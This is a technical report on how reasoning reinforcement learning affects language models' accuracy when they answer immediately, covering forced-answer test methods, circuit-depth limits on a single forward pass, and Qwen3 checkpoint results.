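# Immediate-answer accuracy of language models before and after reasoning reinforcement learning

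## What an immediate answer is and how it is compared before and after training

Reasoning models are large language models that write out their working before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first well-known ones. Much of their strength in mathematics and programming comes from a late stage of training called reasoning reinforcement learning (reasoning RL), in which a program checks the model's final answers and rewards the correct ones.

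Reasoning reinforcement learning (RL) changes a model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output. The model uses the same weights when a user allows it no working and the first tokens it writes are the answer itself, which this report calls an immediate answer. Reasoning RL might therefore make immediate answers more accurate, make them less accurate or have no effect. Researchers have tested this in several ways, but the tests do not all measure the same thing.

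### The forward pass and written reasoning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To produce one token, it runs its input once through a stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the number of layers limits this computation. Each layer reads only what the layer below has computed, so in a network with L layers, information travels at most L steps before the token comes out. A longer question gives the network more positions to process side by side but does not raise this limit.

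Depth grows only when the model writes a token and reads it back as part of the next input. A model that writes 500 tokens of working has 500 passes in sequence, and each can build on the results of earlier ones. A model that must answer immediately has only one pass for each token of the answer. The working is called written reasoning, or a chain of thought, whether or not the user sees it.

### How reasoning RL rewards a model

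Developers build a reasoning model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example responses, and most developers add some training on human preferences. The resulting instruct model does what a user asks but has not learned to write out long reasoning before answering. Reasoning RL can start from a base model or an instruct model.

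*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reward. The model receives a question and writes its working and a final answer. A program called the verifier compares the final answer with the known solution and returns a reward r of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Some developers add a reward for keeping the working and the answer in separate marked parts. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average r.

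A common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples a group of responses to the same question and scores each against the rest:

score of response i = (rᵢ − mean of r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right responses, including their working, more probable and the tokens of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are right, every response is at the mean and scores zero, so the question contributes nothing to the update. He et al. observed this with a small model that already solved its task perfectly before RL began, and training left it unchanged.

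The verifier in this procedure checks only answers that follow written reasoning, so any change in immediate-answer accuracy is a side effect, and accuracy could plausibly rise or fall. Written reasoning consists of many small steps, each computed in one or two forward passes, and training that improves those steps could also improve the quick calculation behind an immediate answer. But the reward does nothing to preserve the ability to answer without written reasoning, and thousands of updates aimed at something else could weaken it.

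### Three degrees of strictness

Take the question "What is 17 × 23 + 6?", whose answer is 397.

In the strictest test, the model's whole response is the answer, such as "397". Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, instruct the model to answer only with the final numeric result and add "Do not show steps." Their two models complied, writing about one token per question. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes a firmer method, in which experimenters append the tag that opens the answer directly after the question, so that the model's next token is part of the answer. The forced answer, described below, is a still firmer method.

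A looser test switches a reasoning model to no-think mode. The model normally writes its working in a marked part of the response called the thinking block. No-think mode leaves this block empty but doesn't restrict what follows, so the model can still work the problem out in its visible reply. It may well write, "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51, which makes 391, and adding 6 gives 397." RL can make this more common because reasoning can leak from the thinking block into the visible reply, as *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) documents for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. A higher no-think score after RL is therefore weak evidence about immediate answers unless someone has checked the replies for written-out working.

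Testers have even less control over commercial models. OpenAI's developer guide lists reasoning-effort settings from "none" and "minimal" up to "max", though the options depend on the model. "Minimal" runs GPT-5 with "few or no reasoning tokens", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, so a bare "397" may follow a few dozen tokens of working that the user never sees. OpenAI introduced "none" with GPT-5.1 and says it makes the model behave like one without reasoning. Even then, the visible reply can contain working. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* reports OpenAI's advice that suitable prompts can push the model towards more careful reasoning at the "none" setting.

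*Using GPT-5.4* says that "none" is both the lowest setting and the default for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Some of the strongest models since then no longer support it. OpenAI offers it on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request for it. OpenAI hides the reasoning text at every setting but reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response. Only lowering the effort does not come close to the strict test, but a tester can come close by combining "none" with an answer-only instruction and checking that the token count is zero and the reply contains only the answer.

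### A forced answer, step by step

Open models allow a stricter procedure because the tester can write part of the model's response. On mathematics benchmarks, He and colleagues use a version of this procedure.

1. The model first solves the problem normally, with its working in the thinking block. The working may run to 16,384 tokens for models with at least 14 billion parameters and to 8,192 for smaller ones. (A tester who wants only the immediate answer can skip this step.)
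2. The experimenters overwrite the contents of the block. The plainest variant leaves it empty. Others fill it to the original length with a neutral token, with random tokens or with the question repeated over and over.
3. They close the block, so that the next token falls in the visible answer.
4. They supply the start of that answer, a fixed phrase that ends in "Final Answer: \boxed{". The model has to carry on from inside the brace, where a number belongs.
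5. They ban the tag that opens a thinking block, so that the model cannot start reasoning again.
6. They let the model write at most 64 tokens, take the most probable token each time, and count the answer as right only if it matches the solution exactly.

Steps 4 and 5 stop the model from working through the problem in the visible reply or in a second thinking block. The 64-token cap still leaves room for a line of arithmetic inside the brace. An answer that includes arithmetic would normally fail the exact match, though, so using that room should lower the model's score more often than it raises it.

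The choice in step 2 affects the score. One Qwen3-8B checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) scored 0.157 on the MATH-500 benchmark with random tokens in the block and 0.274 with the block empty. The questions and the forced phrase were the same. Comparing a "before" score from one variant with an "after" score from another could therefore show a difference of about twelve points even if training had no effect.

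The procedure also needs a control that forces the answer with the original working left in place. A healthy reasoning model should then do about as well as it normally does. Three of the 22 RL checkpoints that He and colleagues evaluated failed this control. Their accuracy was identical whether the block held the full chain, filler or nothing, and the chain never contained the right answer. The researchers left those three out of their main comparison. Forced answers from such a checkpoint cannot be used to compare how the model performs with and without reasoning.

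### What counts as "before"

Every claim that RL raised or lowered immediate accuracy needs an earlier model to compare with, and published work uses three different ones.

When RL starts directly from the base model, that model is in principle the cleanest comparison, because any difference in score comes from the RL. Yue and colleagues used such pairs for mathematics, comparing Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions trained using GRPO and a reward for correctness alone. It is less clear what the difference in score measures. Yue and colleagues observed that base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical replies when the prompt contains no worked examples, and a grader marks those replies wrong even if the model could have computed the answer. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B solved 34.5% of MATH-500 problems on a single try before RL and 74.4% after 150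 steps of GRPO, but the base model solved 96.2% of the problems at least once in 256 tries.

Some of the apparent new skill is thus the habit of replying in the expected form. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) presents evidence that short RL runs mainly teach format, and that a modest gain in reasoning comes with much longer training. Those figures concern answers with reasoning, but immediate answers have the same problem. A base model whose training included no thinking blocks or answer-only instructions may score low for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, which makes RL appear to have improved its immediate answers. The forced phrase removes part of this problem by supplying the format.

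An instruct sibling avoids most of this problem because it usually follows the instruction "answer only". But it shares little with the reasoning model besides the base model. Its developers used different examples and different preference training, so if the two models differ in immediate-answer accuracy, RL is one possible cause among several. The comparison can still show a user which of two released models gives better immediate answers. If RL started from the instruct model itself, as it did with the programming models that Yue and colleagues examined, the instruct model is the parent and the two are again a matched pair.

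The remaining choice is an earlier checkpoint of the same RL run. Data, reward and prompt format are identical, so the comparison isolates the effect of further training, and a series of checkpoints can show a trend rather than a single difference. But it leaves out any change before the first checkpoint. He and colleagues list forced-answer scores for Qwen3 models after 25, 50 or several hundred steps of GRPO, with no row for step zero. If format habits settle in the first few dozen steps, as the work on short runs suggests, a series that begins at step 25 starts too late to show them forming. In some of these runs, the starting model was already a reasoning model, so "before" means before the additional RL, not before any RL.

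### Immediate accuracy and accuracy with reasoning

A is the share of questions a model gets right with an immediate answer, and C is the share it gets right when it can write its reasoning first. Reasoning RL is meant to raise C and usually does. But A cannot be inferred from C alone or from the gap between them alone. The numbers below are invented.

| | A | C | C − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
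| After RL, A rises | 36% | 75% | 39 points |
| After RL, A holds | 30% | 75% | 45 points |
| After RL, A falls | 22% | 75% | 53 points |

In all three outcomes, C rises by 25 points and the gap widens, even in the one where immediate answers improved. The gap can also shrink while immediate answers get worse. For example, if A fell to 22% and C fell to 40%, the gap would shrink to 18 points.

Experiments that delete the reasoning usually report the gap, C − A. For example, He and colleagues find that erasing the chain lowers the accuracy of open reasoning models by 0.52 to 0.82, which is C − A for models that have finished training. This large gap does not by itself show that the models have lost the ability to answer directly, because their A may have been lower before training.

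Small test sets also make estimates of A imprecise. When A is near 30%, the standard error is about two percentage points on a benchmark of 500 questions. It is above eight points on AIME24, the 2024 edition of an American mathematics competition often used to test reasoning models, which has only 30 questions. A change from 30% to 36% on AIME24 is a difference of fewer than two questions.

### Why a forced answer understates what a model can do

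A model forced to answer immediately might have answered more questions correctly under more favorable conditions, still without writing out any working. Its score is therefore best read as a lower bound on its accuracy without working, although one complication raises the score.

During reasoning RL, the model sees a very large number of responses in which a long block of working comes before the answer, and few or none in which an empty block is followed directly by an open brace. A wrong answer after an empty block may therefore reflect the unfamiliar format more than an inability to do the sum. The format is probably more unfamiliar after RL than before, because an instruct model routinely answers short questions directly and a model fresh from RL does not. This difference alone could cause a fall in A.

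Lucky guesses can raise immediate-answer accuracy. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a Meta model that Mehrafarin and Konstas tested, gave 51% correct immediate answers on a yes-or-no puzzle called Web of Lies, about what random guessing would achieve. Free-form numbers are harder to guess, though easier than one might expect. To remove guessable problems from AIME24, whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000, Yue and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Base answer each problem many times without any working. They classed a problem as guessable and dropped it if the model was occasionally right, but with a probability under about 5%. They kept problems that the model answered directly with high probability, because they considered those simply easy. The filter cut the set from 30 problems to 18. Yue and colleagues call it heuristic, since a rare correct answer might also come from partial internal calculation or from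 a memory of the problem. Still, because the model was occasionally right on 12 of the 30 problems, a few correct immediate answers on AIME24 are weak evidence that a model can solve such problems without working.

A model can also have ability that the prompt fails to bring out. To study this, Mehrafarin and Konstas ran LLaMA 3.1 8B on 25 tasks, once with a step-by-step prompt and once with the answer-only prompt. From the step-by-step run they saved the hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the network at each token of the working. They then copied these states, one at a time, into the last position of the answer-only run, just before the first answer token. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. For each question, they computed a direction by averaging the recovering states and subtracting half the average of the failed ones.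 Finally, they reran the answer-only prompt and rotated its last hidden state once to point along that direction.

With no change to the weights, mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, higher than the 69% the model reached with its full written reasoning. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it also rose, from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% with full written reasoning.

That is a large effect, but it does not put the model's true immediate accuracy at 85%. The steered model no longer always answers immediately. It writes 19 tokens per question on average, against about one under the plain prompt, and 39 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, which is enough for a short line of sums. A more serious problem is that computing each direction requires the correct answer and the model's own chain for that question. On a yes-or-no task, a direction chosen because it produces the correct word may not involve any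 solving. The directions also do not transfer. Applying the average direction for a whole task to the same questions gave 46% accuracy again, and training a model to predict the direction from the answer-only prompt brought no gain either.

These objections still leave a narrower conclusion, that the score under an answer-only prompt is not fixed by the weights. Changing one hidden state can move it a long way in either direction (steering towards the failed states cut LLaMA's accuracy to 9%). RL could plausibly shift A in a similar way, by changing how readily the model uses what it can already compute, without changing what a forward pass can do. Mehrafarin and Konstas worked only with instruction-tuned models, and they caution that models trained to reason at length may encode these states differently.

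## What theory says one forward pass can do, whatever the training

A network can't do some tasks in a single forward pass, whatever its weights, because it has too few layers. The theory behind this limit comes from circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how large and deep a network of logic gates must be to compute something. Reasoning RL changes the weights but not the number of layers, so the limit on immediate answers is the same before and after it.

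### One pass as a shallow circuit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, note that information in a transformer can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token. A model that answers immediately therefore has to fit every step of a problem into one pass or find a shortcut that does many of them in parallel. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that with T written tokens, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can.

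One forward pass can still do a lot of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that at most 4,490 elementary operations have to happen one after another in the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models, and at most 11,662 in the largest. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a refined version of this count that, by construction, RL cannot change. The paper also cites a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

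The proofs treat a pass as a circuit in the class TC0. The circuit's depth stays constant as the input grows, its size grows at most polynomially, and each gate can read any number of inputs. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that one transformer pass fits in this class if the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only logarithmically with input length.

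TC0 is powerful enough to include multiplying and dividing long numbers, sorting and counting. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer stays within TC0 even if it writes some tokens before answering, as long as the number of tokens grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.

### The ceiling of a task and the Necessity theorem

He and colleagues turn this into a bound on accuracy. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit reaches on it:

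ceiling(d, s) = the highest Pr[C(x) = y(x)] over all circuits C of depth at most d and size at most nˢ

Here x is a random question of length n and y(x) is its correct answer. We have to fix d and s beforehand, because at any single length a large enough circuit could store all the answers.

They then grade tasks by how low the ceiling is. Following Li and colleagues, they call a task inherently serial if no constant-depth circuit gets every question right. This condition is mild, since a circuit could fail on a vanishing share of the questions and still score close to 100%. On an average-case serial task, the ceiling stays below 100% by a fixed margin for all long enough inputs. On a maximally serial task, the ceiling approaches the guessing baseline as the inputs grow.

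The Necessity theorem concerns a model whose written reasoning someone replaces without reading it, as in a forced answer with filler or an empty thinking block. For every transformer and every task,

accuracy with the reasoning replaced ≤ ceiling(d, s)

where d and s depend only on the network and on how the experimenter makes the replacement. The proof is short. The model may have spent thousands of passes on its reasoning, but once the experimenter throws the text away, none of that work can reach the answer. What still affects the answer is a simple procedure that makes the replacement, followed by one pass that reads the question and the replacement (or a few passes, for an answer of several tokens such as "397"). Each of these is a constant-depth circuit, and a fixed number of constant-depth circuits stacked on top of each other is again a constant-depth circuit. By definition, no such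 circuit beats the ceiling.

The argument does not depend on how the weights were obtained, so the bound applies to base, instruct and reasoning models. An immediate answer is the case in which the replacement is empty.

### Multiplying in the group A5

To show the theorem at work, He and colleagues use a task whose ceiling is known, the "word problem" of a group called A5. This group consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The input is a sequence of n of these rearrangements, and the answer is the single rearrangement that results from applying them in order.

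Take the row ABCDE and two moves. Move g sends the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3 and the one in place 3 to place 1. Move h does the same with places 3, 4 and 5. The product of g, h and g then unfolds like this:

ABCDE → (g) CABDE → (h) CAEBD → (g) ECABD

The result depends on the order of the moves, not just on how often each one occurs. Doing g and then h gives CAEBD, while doing h and then g gives EABCD. For a random sequence, all 60 results are equally likely, so guessing has an accuracy of 1/60, or 0.0167.

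A model that can write solves the task by writing down the row after every move. Without writing, a network could combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine those pairs, and so on. This takes about log₂ n rounds, far fewer than n, but the number of rounds still grows with n while the number of layers is fixed.

Nobody has proved that the constant-depth circuits in TC0 can't solve the word problem of A5. This problem is as hard as any in NC1, a class of circuits whose depth grows with log n, so it lies outside TC0 if and only if the two classes differ. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the conjecture that they differ as widely believed. He et al. assume a slightly stronger form of the conjecture and derive that the ceiling for A5 is 1/60 plus a vanishing term, which makes the task maximally serial. The Necessity theorem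 doesn't need the conjecture.

Small changes to the task can greatly change the ceiling. If all 120 rearrangements of five objects are allowed (the group S5), a circuit can rule out half the answers by counting the moves that amount to an odd number of swaps. The ceiling is then 1/60, double the baseline of 1/120, so the task is average-case serial. If nearly every A5 sequence contains at most three moves that change anything, the task is only inherently serial. The ceiling is 1 for Z60 and A4 × Z5, which, like A5, have 60 elements. Order makes no difference in Z60, which is addition modulo 60. It matters in A4 × Z5, but a constant-depth circuit can still compute the answer.

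*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction in programming terms. Repeatedly adding a fixed amount to a variable is the easier kind of problem, and repeatedly swapping the values of variables is the hard kind.

### Small networks trained from scratch

He and colleagues trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on these groups. Networks that learned to write the running product after every move reached an accuracy of 1.000 on A5 at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written products with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to chance level, between 0.0148 and 0.0188.

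They also ran RL on A5 sequences of 32 moves. The networks first had 3,000 steps of supervised training on written products, which left them well short of perfect. Each network then had 1,500 steps of RL with GRPO, RLOO or PPO, with a reward only for the right final answer. The networks' final accuracy was 0.709 to 0.804 with their reasoning and 0.014 to 0.019 without it.

Both results agree with the theorem, but the ceiling is not the only possible explanation for them. Other networks in the same study learned to answer in a single pass, with the correct running product as the training target at every position. The number of moves they could follow before making mistakes increased with depth, from about 8 with two layers to 30 with four and 110 with eight. The last figure may be an underestimate, because the longest sequences in that comparison had 128 moves. Accuracy on whole sequences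 collapsed at 16 moves with two layers and at 64 with four, but was still 0.886 at 64 moves with eight layers.

A four-layer network can therefore learn to do much of a 32-move product in one pass, yet the four-layer networks that went through RL scored no better than guessing on that task without written reasoning. They had learned to write the products down, and neither the supervised steps nor the reward required them to learn anything else. Networks trained on written products already score at the baseline without them, so RL could not lower their immediate-answer accuracy, and it did not create an ability to answer immediately.

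The two groups with a ceiling of 1 make the point more clearly. The table gives one-pass accuracy on sequences of 128 elements.

| | Z60 | A4 × Z5 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 1 | 1 | about 1/60 |
| Trained to write products, products erased | about 1/60 | about 1/60 | about 1/60 |
| Trained to answer directly, only the final answer as target | about 1/60 | about 1/60 | about 1/60 |
| Trained to answer directly, running product as target | about 1 | about 1/4 | about 1/60 |

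On Z60, the same kind of network scores anywhere from chance to nearly perfect, depending on its training. On A4 × Z5, even the most helpful training signal produced only about 25% accuracy, because the networks narrowed the answer to four candidates and then guessed among them.

Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million A5 sequences and recorded the longest input on which each reached at least 95% accuracy. Each doubling of that length took about 4.8 more layers. Width helped far less, as doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven elements to that length. Their fitted line gives roughly 30 elements for eight layers, well below the 110 that He and colleagues measured. He and colleagues used a slightly lower accuracy threshold (90%), but a gap this large suggests that the training set-up matters as well as depth.

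### Qwen3 on the same problem in words

He and colleagues also gave the word problem to Qwen3 reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The 60 elements became orientations of an object, with names such as "Upright-North". The prompt gave the starting orientation, the list of rotations, and a table for each rotation showing the result from every orientation, so the models needed no group theory. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The researchers then forced an answer, either with that reasoning in place or with filler of the same length replacing it.

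The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on 200 problems per cell. The first number in each cell is accuracy with reasoning and the second is with filler.

| Task | Ceiling | Length 4 | Length 8 | Length 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | about 1/60 | 0.62 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| Z60 | 1 | 0.60 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| A4 × Z5 | 1 | 0.65 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
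| Parity (a coin flipped or left alone) | 1 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.48 |
| Counting marked items | 1 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.97 / 0.17 |

On A5, no model of any size scored above 0.030 without its reasoning, as one would expect from the theorem. But the models did just as badly on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the theoretical limit allows a perfect score. Before the experiment, He and colleagues had predicted that replacing the reasoning would barely lower accuracy on those two groups and on the counting task. They report that the prediction failed and explain that their theorems set only an upper limit on accuracy.

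That explanation is right, but it weakens the A5 result as a test of the theory. If a model can't add four numbers modulo 60 from a table in its prompt without writing anything down, something other than the ceiling is limiting it, and that could also explain its A5 score. The experiment doesn't show whether RL is the cause, because it included only finished reasoning models, not earlier versions of them.

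### Room below the ceiling

The theorem thus implies that no training, RL included, can give a transformer accurate immediate answers to arbitrarily long problems of the A5 kind. Within that limit, training can raise or lower immediate accuracy, and real models often fall far short of the limit. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, transformers trained directly on state tracking failed to generalise to longer inputs even on the simplest kind, where each variable receives a value only once. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) likewise concludes that existing results on what transformers can express do not explain what they learn to generalise.

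The limit also applies only to long inputs, and the proofs don't establish how long. Merrill and Sabharwal show that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for a sequence of n elements, where the brackets mean rounding up. By that formula, there is a 32-layer transformer that solves the A5 problem in one pass for up to 64 elements, and an 80-layer one that does so for up to 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal quote 107 and about 440,000 because they don't round up.) Qwen3 already failed at four elements, which need only 13 layers. Its prompt is harder than the bare problem, because the model also has to look up each rotation in a table, but a few extra layers per step would hardly make the limit matter at that length.

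Ordinary mathematics questions are even further from the cases the theory covers. The operations in "What is 17 × 23 + 6?" are in TC0 even for very long numbers, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model needs to write out steps to answer it. A competition problem may involve a dozen dependent steps, but it has no length n that grows, and a large enough circuit could store the answers to a fixed set of 500 problems. He and colleagues therefore treat the ceilings of MATH-500 and AIME as unknown. RL doesn't move the ceiling, so the ceiling can't explain a drop in a model's immediate-answer accuracy on those benchmarks, and a rise means the model was below its ceiling before RL.

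## Controlled runs that test mathematics answers with the reasoning removed

He et al. tested Qwen3 models on MATH-500 at several checkpoints within an RL run, using an empty thinking block to force immediate answers. They wanted to find out how much accuracy depends on written reasoning, but their empty-block scores also provide a controlled measure of how immediate-answer accuracy changed during RL. In their best comparison, immediate-answer accuracy fell by three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

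### The training runs

He and colleagues trained the models with GRPO on mathematics problems from two collections, DeepScaleR and the harder part of DeepMath. Before training, they removed every problem that shared an n-gram (a run of n consecutive words) with MATH-500, AIME24 or AIME25. This matters more for immediate answers than for reasoned ones, because a model trained on a test problem can produce a memorized answer without reasoning. The filter doesn't cover Qwen3's pretraining data, so some correct immediate answers may still be memorized. That should affect all the checkpoints of a run about equally.

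The runs used three kinds of reward:

- A correct reward pays for a right final answer. Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B received it.
- A random reward is a pseudo-random bit that has nothing to do with the answer. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and the base models of both sizes received it.
- A format-only reward pays for the form of the answer. He and colleagues evaluated one Qwen3-4B checkpoint trained this way.

Alibaba had already post-trained the models without "Base" in their names into reasoning models. The random reward is a control. It contains no information about mathematics, so if immediate accuracy also falls under it, the cause is more likely repeated weight updates than the reward for correct reasoning.

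The table gives two MATH-500 accuracy scores for each of the 19 checkpoints in the main comparison. Both are measured on forced answers, one with the model's own reasoning left in the thinking block and the other with the block empty.

| Starting model | Reward | Step | Problems | With reasoning | Empty block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | correct | 25 | 64 | 0.891 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3-4B | correct | 50 | 64 | 0.953 | 0.312 |
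| Qwen3-4B | correct | 425 | 500 | 0.573 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-8B | correct | 45 | 500 | 0.853 | 0.304 |
| Qwen3-8B | correct | 255 | 500 | 0.782 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3-14B | correct | 110 | 500 | 0.874 | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-4B | random | 25 | 200 | 0.870 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | random | 25 | 500 | 0.573 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | random | 50 | 500 | 0.557 | 0.266 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | random | 100 | 500 | 0.607 | 0.276 |
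| Qwen3-4B-Base | random | 150 | 500 | 0.610 | 0.278 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | random | 200 | 500 | 0.602 | 0.276 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | random | 300 | 500 | 0.594 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | random | 30 | 500 | 0.615 | 0.320 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | random | 45 | 500 | 0.627 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | random | 105 | 500 | 0.618 | 0.336 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | random | 150 | 500 | 0.695 | 0.304 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | random | 195 | 500 | 0.669 | 0.300 |
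| Qwen3-8B-Base | random | 300 | 500 | 0.644 | 0.310 |

Immediate accuracy fell in both correct-reward runs that have more than one checkpoint. With the random reward, it hardly changed in the 4B base model and varied by less than four points in the 8B base model.

### How much of the fall could be chance

The models generated four responses to each of the 500 problems, which makes 2,000 records per checkpoint. That number overstates the sample size for the empty block, because the model should give the same answer to a problem all four times. The four responses differ only in their reasoning, which the experimenters delete, and the model then writes its answer by always choosing the most probable token.

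The scores are consistent with the four answers to each problem being identical when the block is empty. If they always are, accuracy on 500 problems has to be a multiple of 1/500, or 0.002. All 16 empty-block scores from checkpoints tested on 500 problems are multiples of 0.002, while many of the scores with filler in the block are not. The effective sample for the empty-block scores is therefore about 500.

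The standard error of an accuracy p on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Qwen3-8B, this gives:

- step 45: √(0.304 × 0.696 / 500) = 0.021
- step 255: √(0.274 × 0.726 / 500) = 0.020
- difference: √(0.021² + 0.020²) = 0.029

The fall of 0.030 is about one standard error. With n = 2,000, the standard error of the difference would be 0.014, so the same fall would be just over two standard errors and would look significant.

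This calculation treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of problems. Both checkpoints answered the same 500, so comparing them problem by problem would be more precise. The model went from 152 correct answers to 137, a net loss of 15. If it newly failed 20 problems and newly solved 5, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but if it newly failed 60 and newly solved 45, chance could explain the change. The released records contain only aggregate scores, which don't show how many problems changed in each direction.

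The fall in Qwen3-4B looks larger, from 0.297 to 0.218, but the first figure is 19 correct answers out of 64, with a standard error of 0.057. The difference between the two checkpoints is about 1.3 times its own standard error. The 64 problems may also be easier or harder than the full set. The checkpoint with 25 steps of random reward, which scored 0.280 on 200 problems, is a somewhat better starting point. The fall from that score is about 1.7 times its standard error, though the two checkpoints come from different runs.

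Accuracy fell in both cases, which is weak evidence of a real decline. The results are consistent with anything from no change to a loss of eight or nine points at 8B.

### What was in the block

He and colleagues also forced answers with other text in the thinking block. In the 8B run, the change between the two checkpoints depended heavily on that text.

| Contents of the block | Step 45 | Step 255 | Change |
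|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | 0.853 | 0.782 | −0.071 |
| The same reasoning, sentences shuffled | 0.839 | 0.690 | −0.149 |
| The same reasoning, tokens shuffled | 0.271 | 0.079 | −0.192 |
| Nothing | 0.304 | 0.274 | −0.030 |
| The question, repeated | 0.296 | 0.268 | −0.028 |
| A neutral filler token, repeated | 0.266 | 0.188 | −0.078 |
| Random tokens | 0.244 | 0.157 | −0.087 |

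The falls with filler and random tokens are probably real, because they are about three standard errors or more even if we count only 500 problems. Meaningless text in place of the reasoning seems to disrupt the later checkpoint more. A loss of ability to do mathematics in one pass looks less likely, because it should affect the last four rows equally, and two of those fell by only three points. Longer filler is also an unlikely explanation, because the repeated question is as long as the original reasoning too.

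An empty block is also unfamiliar to such a model, so the same effect could explain some of the three-point fall. But the 4B run doesn't show this pattern. At step 425, its scores with filler, random tokens and an empty block were all between 0.205 and 0.218.

### General damage as a rival explanation

In the two runs where immediate accuracy fell, accuracy with reasoning also fell, from 0.853 to 0.782 at 8B and from about 0.9 to 0.573 at 4B. The 8B drop is nearly three standard errors, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the drop in immediate accuracy.

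Training a model for too long can damage it generally, which would lower both its accuracy with reasoning and its immediate accuracy. The proportional losses are roughly consistent with this. The 8B model lost 8% of its accuracy with reasoning and 10% of its immediate accuracy. The 4B model, measured from step 25, lost 36% and 27%, respectively.

Some of the loss with reasoning may instead come from the test's token limit. Models of this size could write at most 8,192 tokens of reasoning, so a chain that RL had made longer than that would be cut off before reaching an answer. This would lower accuracy with reasoning but not immediate accuracy, which is measured with an empty reasoning block. The smaller fall in immediate accuracy would then need a separate explanation.

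No run here clearly shows RL raising accuracy with reasoning while lowering immediate accuracy. The closest case is Qwen3-8B-Base between steps 30 and 150. Accuracy with reasoning rose by eight points and immediate accuracy fell by 1.6 points (eight problems), which is well within the noise. The reward in that run was random, so it isn't reasoning RL in the usual sense.

### Missing comparisons

The table has no row for step zero, but the starting models are public, and forcing answers from them with the same procedure would supply the missing row. He et al. also didn't train a base model with the correct reward, which would be the cleanest test of reasoning RL.

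The table also leaves out the three checkpoints whose forced answers ignored the reasoning.

| Starting model | Reward | Step | Accuracy with any contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | format only | 750 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-4B | random | 475 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3-8B | random | 285 | 0.325 |

These models may have scored the same with every version of the block because they had stopped writing reasoning. The replacements are as long as the original chain, so if the chain is empty, the replacements are empty too and the scores must be identical. The 8B model's 0.325 would then be an immediate-answer score, close to those of the other 8B checkpoints. The two 4B scores would mean that immediate accuracy had fallen from about 0.28 to almost zero.

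Leaving these checkpoints out makes sense for measuring what the reasoning contributes. But it removes the study's two largest drops in immediate-answer accuracy, which are relevant to whether training harms immediate answers. Neither model received a reward for correctness, so the drops don't show that reasoning RL has this effect, but they do show that GRPO can greatly reduce immediate-answer accuracy.

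### Base and post-trained models of the same size

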